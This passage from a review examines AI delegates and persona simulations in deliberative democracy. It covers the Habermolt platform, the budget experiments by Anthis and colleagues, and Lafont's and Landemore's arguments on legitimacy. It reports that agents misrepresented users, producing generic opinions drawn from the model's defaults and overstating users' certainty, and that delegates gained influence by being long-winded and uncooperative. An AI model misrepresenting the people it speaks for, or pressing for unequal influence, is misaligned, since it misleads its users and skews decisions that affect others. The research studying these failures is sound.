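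| Testing software or a counting rule | The agents' contributions are varied and awkward enough | Add real and deliberately hostile contributions, then run a pilot with people |
| Choosing between meeting designs | Agents react to the design as people do | Reproduce human experiments that the model has not read about, and run sealed monologues |
| Summarising recorded positions | The people concerned recognise their views | Ask them to rate and correct the summary |
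| Forecasting what an informed public would think | Opinions start in the right place and change in the right way | Hold a real deliberative poll on a similar question |

Forecasting needs the most expensive check. Wali and Tayyab propose holding a small deliberative poll on the subject, giving matched personas the same briefing, and comparing how the two groups' views change. They would check questions about political opponents separately from policy questions, and reject a model whose personas move the wrong way on the former. If the personas move the right way but too far, they would scale the changes down. Scaling can correct the average change without making the changes depend on the arguments, so personas that soften toward opponents after reading about pasta would still pass.

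Accuracy on one question may also be a poor guide to accuracy on the next. GPT-6-sol missed Korean opinion by 11 points on environmental penalties and by 45 on housing loans, with the same personas and method. Organisers who wanted to forecast opinion on housing would therefore need real deliberation about housing to check the simulation, and they could then use the result of that deliberation directly. Simulation would save them money only if the same calibration held for many later questions, which neither of these studies has shown.

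## What happened when AI agents deliberated for real people?

Unlike simulated people, real people can object to what a model writes in their name. Two studies from 2026 gave AI delegates to real people. Low and colleagues opened a public website, Habermolt, and analysed how people used it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. It also lists earlier tests of agents in narrower roles, such as attending meetings for absent colleagues and negotiating on a user's behalf.

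### Habermolt, step by step

Habermolt came out of a 2026 research fellowship. Two of its builders, Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, call it the first public platform of its kind. At the time of the analysis it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. It works like this:

1. The agent interviews its user in a casual chat, with short messages and one question at a time.
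2. It saves what it learns about the user's views in a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation.
3. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic first.
4. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
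5. It reads everyone's opinions and may write a candidate consensus statement.
6. Every agent ranks all the candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
7. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the software then recounts.

People can also connect agents that they run themselves, with a different language model or different instructions.

Deliberations have no rounds and no automatic end, so a new statement can arrive after most agents have submitted their rankings. The software then places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next visit. This placement can decide the result, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. In the example of the nine members whose rankings of a low, a medium and a high parking charge formed a cycle, the software might enter a fourth option in second place on all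 nine rankings. That option would win before any agent had considered it, beating the low charge by 5 to 4, the medium one by 6 to 3 and the high one by 7 to 2.

This can't happen when one statement is a clear favourite, because most agents will already have it in the top half of their rankings. Agents can also move the new statement later. But Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests agents may rarely have moved it.

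### How alike the opinions were

Low and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that relies on its memory represents its user as well as one that has just interviewed them on the topic. They had no direct measure of this, so they compared how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. Software scored each pair of opinions for similarity in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
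|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| Submitted by an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more like the others (the correlation between memory length and similarity was 0.15).

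Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic replaced what the agent knew about its user. Agents that people ran elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar to one another, so the problem is probably not specific to one model.

This suspicion is reasonable, but similarity doesn't directly measure how faithfully the agents represent users. If 50 users of a website agree with one another, 50 similar opinions represent them correctly. Some of the similarity may also come from the instructions, which told agents to open with a clear claim. The interview figure is based on only 33 opinions, and users chose whether to be interviewed, so those interviewed may have differed from other users, for example by caring more about the topic.

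An interview can also introduce differences of opinion that users did not have before it. In Low and Duys's example, a deliberation on banning social media for people under 15, a parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If two agents asked two like-minded parents different questions, they would produce more diverse opinions but represent at least one parent worse.

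Fulay and colleagues note that researchers usually score AI representatives against people's stated preferences. Habermolt could do the same by asking a random sample of users to write their own opinion before seeing two written by their AI representative, one from memory and one after an interview. The comparison would no longer depend on who had chosen to be interviewed.

### Ten ways to produce one statement

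Agents on Habermolt write and rank the candidate statements. Low and colleagues worried that agents would write to win rather than to express what their users believed. They compared the procedure with nine alternatives, using opinions from ten deliberations, and had two language models judge the results.

To score how representative a statement was, a judge read an agent's opinion and its memory of the user, then chose between that statement and a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the statement over the baseline, so the baseline itself scores 0.50 by definition. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 to 5. "We must prioritise ethical AI" would get 1. To get 4, a statement has to specify who must do what, with at least one binding detail such as a deadline.

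In the table, each cell gives the score from GPT-5.4-mini and then the score from Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Representative (0 to 1) | Actionable (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes a plain statement | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes the most specific position the majority supports | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes a position that a large minority or slim majority holds passionately | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
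| Habermolt: agents write and rank, Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted by another method | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| A model writes 15 varied statements, agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| A model writes several strong positions, agents rank them | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents write statements centred on their own user's view, then rank them | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
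| The same statements; a model picks the most acceptable of the top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| The same statements; a model picks the one people could most easily disagree with | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Both judges found Habermolt's statements the most representative and the specific statements the most actionable. Low and colleagues explain that the two aims conflict because a statement that suits almost every agent has to stay close to the views they already share, which tends to make it general. Naming an actor, mechanism or deadline gives some agents a reason to object. A council could do more with "Charge £5 until 10 p.m. from January" than with the parking group's vague statement about unnecessary trips, but Ana, who wants £1, would probably reject it.

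However, the judges disagreed about how much representativeness the specific statements lost. GPT-5.4-mini preferred them to the plain ones only 26 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred them 87 per cent of the time. In Claude's judgements, asking for specificity nearly doubled the actionability score of Habermolt's procedure with almost no loss of representativeness, but in GPT's the loss was severe. Low and colleagues' main comparison averages the two judges, which hides this disagreement. With only ten deliberations and no users' ratings, nobody can tell which judge was closer to what people think.

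The comparison also does not settle whether the same agents should both write and rank statements. When a separate model wrote the statements, it was instructed to write positions that appealed to different coalitions or that a minority held strongly. A statement written for one coalition will suit the other agents less. A fairer test would give the separate model the same instructions as Habermolt's agents, which were to find common ground.

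Low and colleagues had each judge compare every pair of statements in both orders and counted only consistent choices. They also replaced their first actionability scale after Claude gave 95 per cent of statements the same score. But the judges knew the users only through what the agents had written about them. If Ana's agent had wrongly recorded that she wanted £4, a statement proposing £4 would still look representative of her.

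### Eight of 91 users

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also report that 82 per cent of opinions were never revised. The other 18 per cent seems a lot for eight people to have revised, so either they were very active or the count includes updates that agents made on their own.

The other 83 users may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may never have read them. Low and Duys suspect they didn't look, because people don't bother to check an agent when the deliberation's outcome changes nothing. Users might be far more careful if the outcome determined their rent, for example. To find out which explanation is right, Habermolt could pay a random sample of these users to read their agents' opinions and mark any mistakes.

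Habermolt sent each user a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions. A language model chose the action most likely to misrepresent the user, judging by the agent's memory of them. This can catch an opinion that contradicts the memory, but it helps little if the agent misunderstood the user and saved the mistake.

In 12 recorded exchanges, a user criticised an opinion in writing and asked the agent to rewrite it. Nine ended with a saved revision, and the user gave up in the other three. About half of the complaints followed a one-off email that pointed users to high-risk opinions, so this set is weak evidence of how often people complain unprompted.

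Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others added considerations the agent had left out, and one found the text too hard to understand. The agents' instructions may have caused many of these problems. They were meant to bring out each user's actual position, so they barred agents from using words such as "however" or presenting both sides. This probably made some users sound more certain than they were.

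Rewriting did not always help. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. In two of the nine successful exchanges, users added substantial text by hand.

Even a successful correction doesn't change the opinions an agent has already given in other deliberations. Suppose Ana's agent has said in 12 deliberations that she wants to restrict cars, when she only wants to reduce fumes. If she corrects one opinion and the agent updates its memory, its future opinions should be right, but the other 11 stay as they were unless she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues point out that more active agents create more of this work.

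### Wordier and less cooperative agents

Anthis and colleagues first tested their AI delegates, which they call "pluralistic agents", on persona agents that played the people being represented. In 1,000 deliberations, the delegates drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed because the delegates already agreed. The personas found the rule they most wanted in 90 per cent of their own groups' policies, but also in 69 per cent of policies from groups where they had no delegate. Much of the apparent success came from rules that almost every group adopted. For example, 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some actions.

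The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which delegates had to divide a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio), the priorities were better detection tools, public education, penalties for people who post deepfakes, and a right to have them removed. After each round of messages, a separate model called the Policy Writer revised the budget.

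The researchers measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the persona's own:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences, in percentage points).

If a persona wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 deliberations, delegates gained influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Delegates that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference. Delegates based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models, and those based on Mistral Large had less.

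The researchers then ran 6,000 deliberations using only Google's Gemini models and found the same pattern. The table gives the size of each effect in that experiment. The figures in the first two rows are based on the assumption that the average effect per word and per point on the scale was constant.

| Difference between two delegates | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
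| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 points |
| Asking for the persona's exact percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 points |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |

These effects are best compared with the benefit of having a delegate, which was only about six points. A persona's budget had an average similarity of 75 to the budgets of groups in which it had a delegate, and 69 to those of groups in which it had none. Writing at the greatest length instead of the shortest added more than half as much similarity as having a delegate did.

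Honest figures worked at least as well as exaggerated ones, so users would have had no reason to overstate their preferences, but they might have gained by asking for a long-winded, stubborn delegate. If everyone did so, the advantage of having one might disappear, and the discussion would be longer and less cooperative.

Every delegate sent one message per round, so unequal turns cannot explain these differences. Some of the bias may come from the Policy Writer, which might give more weight to long messages or to those it read last. The experiment also does not show that delegates persuaded one another. Jang and colleagues found that persona agents changed sides about as often when they could not see anyone else's arguments as when they could. The Policy Writer could also have produced the six-point gain just by combining the delegates' requests.

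### What 746 people preferred

In the experiment with real people, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget, in random order and on different topics. The researchers recruited them online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation.

In the first process, direct discussion, the participant exchanged messages with four persona agents while the Policy Writer drafted the budget. In the second, an AI delegate interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four interviews with persona agents and wrote the budget alone.

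| | Direct discussion | AI delegate | Single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues emphasise that delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Delegates closed less of the gap on the other two satisfaction measures, with 53 per cent (0.8 of 1.5 points) on the final ratings in the table and about 40 per cent on ratings during the process. They still did better than the single AI on every measure.

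Delegates did better on fairness, where they closed 82 per cent of the gap and did not differ significantly from direct discussion. Participants generally thought their delegate had represented them accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't say, but these judgements explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. Some people apparently wanted to take part for its own sake. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

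People with less cooperative delegates liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. This makes unequal influence harder to fix, because a company that designed delegates to please their users would make them more assertive, and assertive delegates also pull the result further towards their users.

Participants' own answers about the budget also changed, and they may have changed their minds. Their preferred allocations moved by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 with a delegate, and they also moved somewhat with the single AI. Because participants took the processes in random order, the 1.5-point difference between direct discussion and delegation is good evidence that speaking for oneself had a slightly larger effect. It is harder to tell how much of the total change each process caused, because there was no control group that simply answered twice.

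The result also doesn't show that deliberation by delegates changes the views of people who don't follow it. Participants could follow their delegate's discussion, and the researchers asked what they thought of it after each round. They may have learned from reading the arguments, but reading them takes up time that a delegate is supposed to save. A user of Habermolt, by contrast, may not know that a deliberation has taken place.

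Even in direct discussion, the study grouped each participant only with agents, so the rating of 7.6 is for talking to machines rather than deliberating with other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, but they had not experienced such a discussion in the study. Some found it hard to keep up with the agents, which might not have been a problem in a human group.

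### Comparing the evidence

| | Habermolt | Anthis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How delegates learn people's views | Chats saved in a long-term memory, sometimes with a topic interview | A short interview on the topic just before the discussion |
| Evidence on representation | Similarity between opinions | Participants' own ratings of accuracy |
| How views are combined | Agents rank statements; the Schulze method picks one | A model reads the discussion and writes a budget |
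| Evidence on aggregation | AI judges' scores | Similarity to personas' budgets; people's satisfaction |
| What people can revise | Everything their agent wrote | Nothing their delegate said |
| Evidence on revision | Number of users who revised an opinion | Change in people's own budgets |

Participants' ratings are more direct evidence of how well an agent represents someone than similarity between opinions. But Anthis and colleagues gave their delegates an easier task than Habermolt's agents can face. Each participant had discussed the four priorities with the delegate a few minutes earlier, whereas a Habermolt agent may have to write about a subject its user has never mentioned. The good ratings therefore support Habermolt's practice of interviewing users on the topic when users are available, but they don't show that its agents were accurate.

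Habermolt takes one ranking from each agent and weights them all equally, so a long opinion does not get extra votes, though it may still affect which statements other agents write. In the budget experiments nobody voted, and a delegate's influence depended entirely on how the Policy Writer responded to its messages. A formal vote on two or three draft budgets would have limited that dependence.

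Both teams also found that agents readily agree on general text. Low and colleagues got statements that were hard to act on, and Anthis and colleagues got similar sets of rules from most groups. With the budget, delegates had to say what they would give up, so a budget is a better format for questions that can be put in numbers.

The studies measured revision differently. Low and colleagues counted edits but could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. Anthis and colleagues measured changes in people's preferences but did not let them correct a delegate. A study could do both by letting people correct their delegate during the discussion and asking for their own preferences before and after.

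Neither study shows how delegates would perform in a binding decision. Habermolt's users chose to join a website about AI delegates. The other study recruited its participants from an online panel, and those who already used AI more or viewed it more favourably were more satisfied with all three processes. A city that gave every resident a delegate would have to represent many people who distrust the technology and would never have signed up.

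### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | What it should improve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interview users on each topic | Similar, generic opinions | More varied opinions, but not a randomised comparison |
| Abstain when the memory says too little | Invented positions | In Habermolt's instructions; no test of whether agents abstain at the right times |
| Email users about doubtful opinions | Rare corrections | Tried, without a comparison group |
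| Ask whether an edit marks an error or a change of mind | Uninterpretable edits | None |
| Divide the memory into traceable parts | Old opinions that stay wrong | None |
| Rewrite the winning statement to be more specific | Vague results | None for the two steps together |
| Give each delegate a speaking budget | Unequal influence | None |

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a speaking budget, such as up to ten turns to use whenever it chooses. This would remove the fixed speaking order, but delegates might save their turns for the end, when they expect to have the most influence. Long messages would also still have an advantage. Limiting words instead of turns would address length more directly, but someone with a complicated problem might need more words than someone who agrees with the draft.

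Another approach would be to change what the Policy Writer reads. In the single-AI process, it first had to summarise each person's opinion in at most 20 words. Adding a similar step to the delegates' discussion would give every position about the same space, regardless of its delegate's style. The researchers did not test whether this would equalise influence, but it would be easy to repeat their experiment with and without the summaries.

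Using the same language model for every delegate would remove differences between models. But Low and Duys warn that delegates nobody corrects end up reflecting the company behind their model, which makes everyone who uses it sound alike. Equal influence does little for people if their delegates all argue for the model's default views.

Low and colleagues propose a memory made of separate entries, with a record of which contributions each entry shaped, so that a correction can carry through to earlier opinions. Ana's memory might include "works nights", "has no bus after midnight" and "wants to restrict cars". If she corrected the last entry, the software could find all 12 opinions that had relied on it and suggest changes for her to approve all at once. This would be safer than rewriting old opinions automatically.

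If the agent misrepresented a user's opinions, any result that depended on them may need a recount. If the user has changed her mind, only the deliberations still open need her new view. Asking users which it was, as Low and colleagues propose, would settle many of these cases. The complaints on Habermolt suggest the question needs more than two possible answers, because some users thought the agent had the right position but had stated it too strongly or left something out. People may also misremember what they used to think, so their answers would be useful but not fully reliable.

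These remedies all assume one agent per person. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could sway the result by sending several agents to Habermolt. The Schulze method's independence of clones protects against duplicate statements, but a person with ten agents could still submit ten rankings. Low and Duys suggest using game theory to study how easily people could exploit different counting rules. A public authority would also have to check that each agent belonged to a different person, which would make it harder to take part anonymously.

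## Why should people who took no part accept the result?

Most people affected by a deliberative decision take no part in making it. The Irish assembly on drugs had 99 members and a chair, in a country of about five million people. If a city adopts an assembly's parking charge, every driver has to pay it, including those who have never heard of the assembly.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont holds that people govern themselves only if they can endorse as their own the laws they have to obey. She therefore argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that letting assemblies make binding decisions would make a political system less democratic, even if it led to better decisions.

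Supporters say people should trust an assembly because its members are like the public and because they have thought the question through. According to Lafont, the second reason undermines the first. The members' opinions may well match the public's on the first day, but by the last day they have heard evidence that other people have not, and many have changed their views.

If supporters of a citizens' panel stop claiming that its members resemble the public and rely instead on the quality of its decision, they face the objection that a panel of experts might decide better, as might one that left out citizens with a bias on the issue. And if uninformed opinion deserves little weight, it is hard to explain why everyone should vote in elections.

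Supporters could also say that the assembly shows what the public would think if it were informed. Lafont accepts this for the majority of the public, but an assembly's minority has heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who took no part can't tell which side she would have joined, so she would be deferring blindly if she adopted the majority's view.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three kinds of blind deference:

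| Kind | What the person lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Any reason to expect the decision to match what she would choose on reflection | A voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin |
| Reflective | Any reason at all for deferring to this decision-maker | A voter copies a stranger's ballot without wondering why |
| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | A voter follows a party that shares her values on a technical pension law |

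Lafont objects to the political kind of deference, even when citizens consent to it. She argues that citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can revoke the decision later. But she does not object to a voter following a like-minded party on pensions.

She also argues that nobody can make a conclusion their own without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose an assembly recommends a £5 parking charge. A resident who accepts it should probably also favour a discount for electric cars if the reason is traffic fumes, but probably not if the reason is that the city needs money. A resident who knows only that the assembly chose £5 can obey the decision but can't work out what else it commits her to.

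### Advice, published reasons and trusted proxies

Lafont's claim that an absent citizen has no more reason to side with the majority than with the minority seems too strong. If 70 of 100 members support a charge, and the assembly reflects what informed residents would think, about 70 per cent of residents would have supported it too. A resident who doesn't know which side she would have taken can therefore expect to agree with the majority. Lafont accepts a similar argument from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that people who defer to majority rule because it will get them their way most often are not deferring blindly. But the argument gives almost no reason to accept a result of 39 to 38, and none to people who know that their values usually put them in the minority.

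The usual reply to Lafont is that assemblies can advise rather than decide, and she welcomes this. A minority is harder to ignore when it can show that a representative sample came round to its view after hearing both sides than when it only says it is right. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* reports that she and Nadia Urbinati would keep a proposed European assembly subordinate to the people, who would decide through elected representatives or sometimes a referendum.

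Even when an assembly only gives advice, people can follow it without looking at the reasons, which is blind deference. Lafont imagines a referendum in which voters with no view of their own copy an assembly's recommendation and raise support for it from 65 to 80 per cent. Opponents would then face what looked like an overwhelming public verdict, although some of the votes came from people who had never considered the question.

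Organisers can publish the assembly's evidence and reasons so that others can test them. Lafont agrees, but points out that people who do this are trusting their own judgement rather than the assembly's. The assembly still helps them, because a clear case for and against a proposal saves them a lot of work. But getting people to read it is difficult in practice. After the Vilnius assembly, only 24 per cent of residents had heard of citizens' assemblies as a way to take part in decisions.

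The remaining reply is that people already rely on parties, unions and charities to do their thinking on many issues. Lafont accepts this, because people choose proxies whose values they share. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. A representative assembly includes people who would side with each, so its majority is not this kind of proxy.

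Organisers could partly fix this by publishing members' opening views alongside their final votes. Suppose 12 members began by opposing any parking charge and eight of them ended up supporting a £5 charge. A driver who opposes the charge would then have some reason to think the evidence might have persuaded her too. It would be a weak reason, because drivers who volunteer for an assembly may be easier to persuade than those who decline.

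### Landemore's case for real power

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks keeping assemblies advisory is the greater danger. Interviewed by Claudia Chwalisz in *Politics Without Politicians*, she calls electoral democracy a form of oligarchy because it concentrates power among wealthy, educated and well-connected people. In her view, purely advisory assemblies do little to change this. They are weak and easy to capture, and can give people the illusion of power without any control.

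She argues that giving ordinary citizens binding power has already worked. After Michigan amended its constitution, a commission of four Republican voters, four Democrats and five independents drew the state's electoral maps. She also regards the French climate assembly as effectively a legislature, because President Macron had promised to enact its proposals by regulation or put them to a parliamentary vote or a referendum.

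The members decided against a referendum on their proposals because they feared the public would reject them. According to Landemore they were wrong, since polls showed public support for almost all the proposals. The episode fits her argument because it suggests that people outside an assembly can agree with its conclusions. It also fits Lafont's, because the assembly misjudged public opinion and so gave up a referendum that would have let the public debate and endorse the proposals.

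The two are closer than they first appear. In a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, Joshua Cohen summarises the model in Landemore's earlier book, *Open Democracy*. A randomly selected assembly would have wide powers, but citizens could put items on its agenda and contribute online, and central issues would go to a referendum. Much of the disagreement is therefore about decisions that never reach a referendum. Ethan Leib, another contributor, asks how an assembly that only has to explain itself can replace one that voters can remove.

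Daniela Cammack argues that unless everyone who wanted to take part could have done so, we can't assume that those who stayed away are comfortable with others deciding for them. An election meets this condition, unlike a lottery. The ancient Athenians used lotteries, but they also held mass meetings where any citizen could vote.

Lafont also has a practical worry that decisions made without the public may not last. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposes a commission, partly made up of ordinary citizens, to oversee criminal sentencing and stop politicians from exploiting public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that hardly any European politician could use such anger to bring back the death penalty, because most Europeans have settled their view of it, and that a commission that bypassed the public would leave people as easy to stir up as before. She is probably right about what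 makes a policy secure, but persuading a whole country can take decades, and somebody has to set sentences in the meantime.

### Do people accept assembly decisions?

Whether people accept an assembly's decision is a different question from whether they should. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien surveyed people who had not taken part. According to Lafont, respondents were significantly more likely to accept an assembly's overall outcome if they saw its members as "like them", even after the researchers allowed for how much they liked the outcome. She does not say how large the difference was. The cause is also uncertain, because people who already approve of assemblies may be quicker to see the members as like themselves.

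"Like them" mostly meant an ordinary citizen rather than a politician. But respondents also wanted enough members who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, as well as people from the opposing camp. Lafont takes this as a sign that the public is not willing to defer to just any group of ordinary citizens.

The British survey experiment on reserved places for people affected by climate policy had a stronger design, because researchers randomly assigned the descriptions. However, it compared two ways of choosing an assembly, and so can't show whether losers accept an assembly's decision more readily than a council's. To find out, researchers could ask people what charge they want, then randomly vary both the outcome and who decided it. The figures here are invented:

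| Who decided | Accept a result they wanted | Accept a result they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 80% | 30% |
| Assembly | 82% | 45% |

In this example, liking the outcome would matter most, raising acceptance by 50 points under the council and 37 under the assembly. Using the assembly instead of the council would raise acceptance by only two points among winners but by 15 among losers. Averaging the two effects would hide the larger effect on losers, which matters more because winners rarely need persuading.

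### Can representatives reach better answers than everyone together?

One argument for deferring to a smaller group is that it may be more likely to get the answer right. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple agents (not language models) follow fixed rules.

Each run has 500 reasons for or against a proposition. Each reason is a number, such as +5.2 or −8, whose size is its strength. The correct answer is "for" if their sum is above zero and "against" if it is below. Each of 169 agents starts with seven random reasons and takes the side they support.

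In full deliberation, one agent per round tells everyone a randomly chosen reason. In representative deliberation, the agents spend the first half of the rounds in 13 separate groups. Each group then produces a representative, a new agent that collects seven reasons by asking random members for their strongest. The 13 representatives share reasons with one another for the second half. Berger and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the share of representatives who ended up right with the share of all agents who did in full deliberation.

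| Memory | Rounds | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5 | Representatives, by about 4% |
| Unlimited | 30 | Representatives, by 0.7% |
| Unlimited | 100 | Everyone together, by about 4.6% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | Everyone together, by about 6.3% |
| Seven reasons, dropping those that conflict with the agent's view first | 1,000 | Representatives, by 3.1% |

These results apply to evidence that varies moderately in strength. When a few reasons were far stronger than the rest, full deliberation with unlimited memory never overtook the representatives within 1,000 rounds.

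Berger and colleagues give two explanations. First, representatives pass on only the strongest reasons, which helps when time is short. Second, they restart a discussion that has stalled. Agents that drop conflicting reasons soon stop changing their minds, but they begin to learn again in a new group with a new mix of reasons.

Part of the advantage comes from the setup. The 13 groups talk at the same time, so they air 13 reasons per round while the full assembly airs one. The representatives also begin with strong reasons, whereas members of the full assembly begin with random ones. Berger and colleagues report that representatives do better on difficult problems, those where the evidence is nearly balanced. But difficulty and the variation in the evidence together explained only 0.4 per cent of the differences between runs.

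The model also assumes that there is a correct answer, that all agents agree on which answer each reason supports and how strongly, and that representatives have no agenda of their own. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, it therefore suits questions of fact better than questions of value.

Lafont could accept every result and keep her objection, because the model scores only the representatives. The 169 original agents stop halfway and never receive what the representatives learned, so they remain in the position she criticizes.

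### When the absent person sent an agent

Ana never chose the members of an assembly, but she did authorise her AI delegate, which is supposed to share her views. If the delegate is accurate, she has a reason to expect its choices to match hers, so by Lafont's definition she is not deferring to it blindly. Lafont thinks deferring to an assembly's majority would be blind.

Whether Ana should defer to the group's result is a separate question. Suppose the delegates settle on £4 because the money would pay for a night bus. Her agent agreed because she had told it that she has no bus after midnight. But she had never considered a night bus, and would have said that she doesn't feel safe waiting at a stop at 2 a.m. The agent reported her situation correctly, but the result depends on a reason she never heard and would have rejected.

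Landemore is willing to experiment with delegates. She told Chwalisz that deliberation has several parts, such as listening, processing and producing arguments, and that people might hand some of them to a faithful agent. Handing over all of them would leave people unable to understand the result and make it their own, and they would end up in "blind deference to an AI". Chwalisz cites a related comparison from the scientist David Krakauer, that people who practise on an abacus get better at arithmetic without it, while people who rely on a calculator do not.

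The best defence of delegates is that the realistic alternative is often no voice at all. Ana works in the evenings, and without a delegate the group might never discuss night workers. An imperfect delegate that mentions the missing bus is better for her than none. Almost everyone is in her position when an assembly meets, because the lottery did not pick them.

This is a good reason to let delegates speak, but a weaker reason to treat the result as Ana's own decision. Without a delegate, Ana can say that nobody consulted her, but once her agent has agreed to £4, the city can answer that she was represented. A misrepresented person may therefore be worse off than an absent one. Organisers should also compare delegates with intermediate alternatives, such as reading out a short message from Ana or asking her to vote by phone on the final two options.

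### Conditions for legitimacy

The usual proposals for making delegation legitimate are informed consent, visible reasons, the power to contest and withdraw, and independent checks, each of which protects different people.

| Condition | For someone with a delegate | For someone without one |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | She knows what the agent may discuss and concede | No protection, since they agreed to nothing |
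| Visible reasons | She sees what her agent gave up, and why | They can test the case for the result |
| Power to contest | She can overrule the agent before the count | They can demand a reply, a review or a vote |
| Power to withdraw | She can remove her agent's contribution | No protection, since they still have to pay the charge |
| Independent checks | Someone tests whether agents match their users | Someone tests whether users resemble the public, and whether anyone runs several agents |

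Consent and withdrawal are the easiest conditions for a company to meet, but they give outsiders the least reason to accept the result. They give even users only a limited reason, because on Lafont's account someone can freely agree to defer blindly. Consent would mean more if it covered particular concessions, such as a higher charge in return for a night bus.

Both groups benefit from seeing the reasons for a decision and being able to contest it, and the two work best together. Lafont defends courts that can overturn majority decisions partly because they give the losing side specific reasons it can use to reopen the debate later. A complaint about a delegate's agreement should likewise get a reasoned answer as well as a recount. Revel and Pénigaud add that designers should state their choices openly, so that people can assess them and, where relevant, consent to them. For the parking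 charge, these choices would include the language model, the agents' instructions and the counting rule.

Only eight of 91 Habermolt users had ever revised an opinion, so rights that users have to exercise themselves may protect very few of them. Independent checks matter because they do not depend on Ana finding time to read a transcript. But a checker can only estimate how often agents go wrong, so Ana still needs a way to object when her own agent does.

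### The Democracy Levels framework

How strict these conditions should be depends on how much power the result has. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for this. They designed it for decisions by AI companies and regulators, but it can also be applied to a city that uses AI delegates:

| Level | Who decides | Parking example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority alone | The council sets the charge |
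| L1 | The process informs the authority | Delegates recommend a charge and the council does as it likes |
| L2 | The process specifies a decision | The delegates' rule takes effect unless the council amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | The process binds the authority | The council has no veto if the rule is lawful and workable |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically | Any proposed increase triggers a new deliberation |
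| L5 | Democratic bodies also govern the process | Residents' bodies decide when and how to deliberate |

A high level is not necessarily a good one. Ovadya and colleagues place the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, although the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they are at L1 because they only inform the company.

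The framework therefore adds 13 dimensions for judging whether a process deserves its power. Six concern the quality of the process: representation, informedness, deliberation, substantiveness, robustness and legibility. Three concern the authority's ability and commitment to carry out the result. The other four are public awareness, willingness to participate, accountability and buy-in. Informedness and deliberation mostly serve participants by helping them reach a view they can defend. Awareness, legibility and accountability mostly serve outsiders, who need to know that the process exists, understand it and have someone who holds the authority to its promises.

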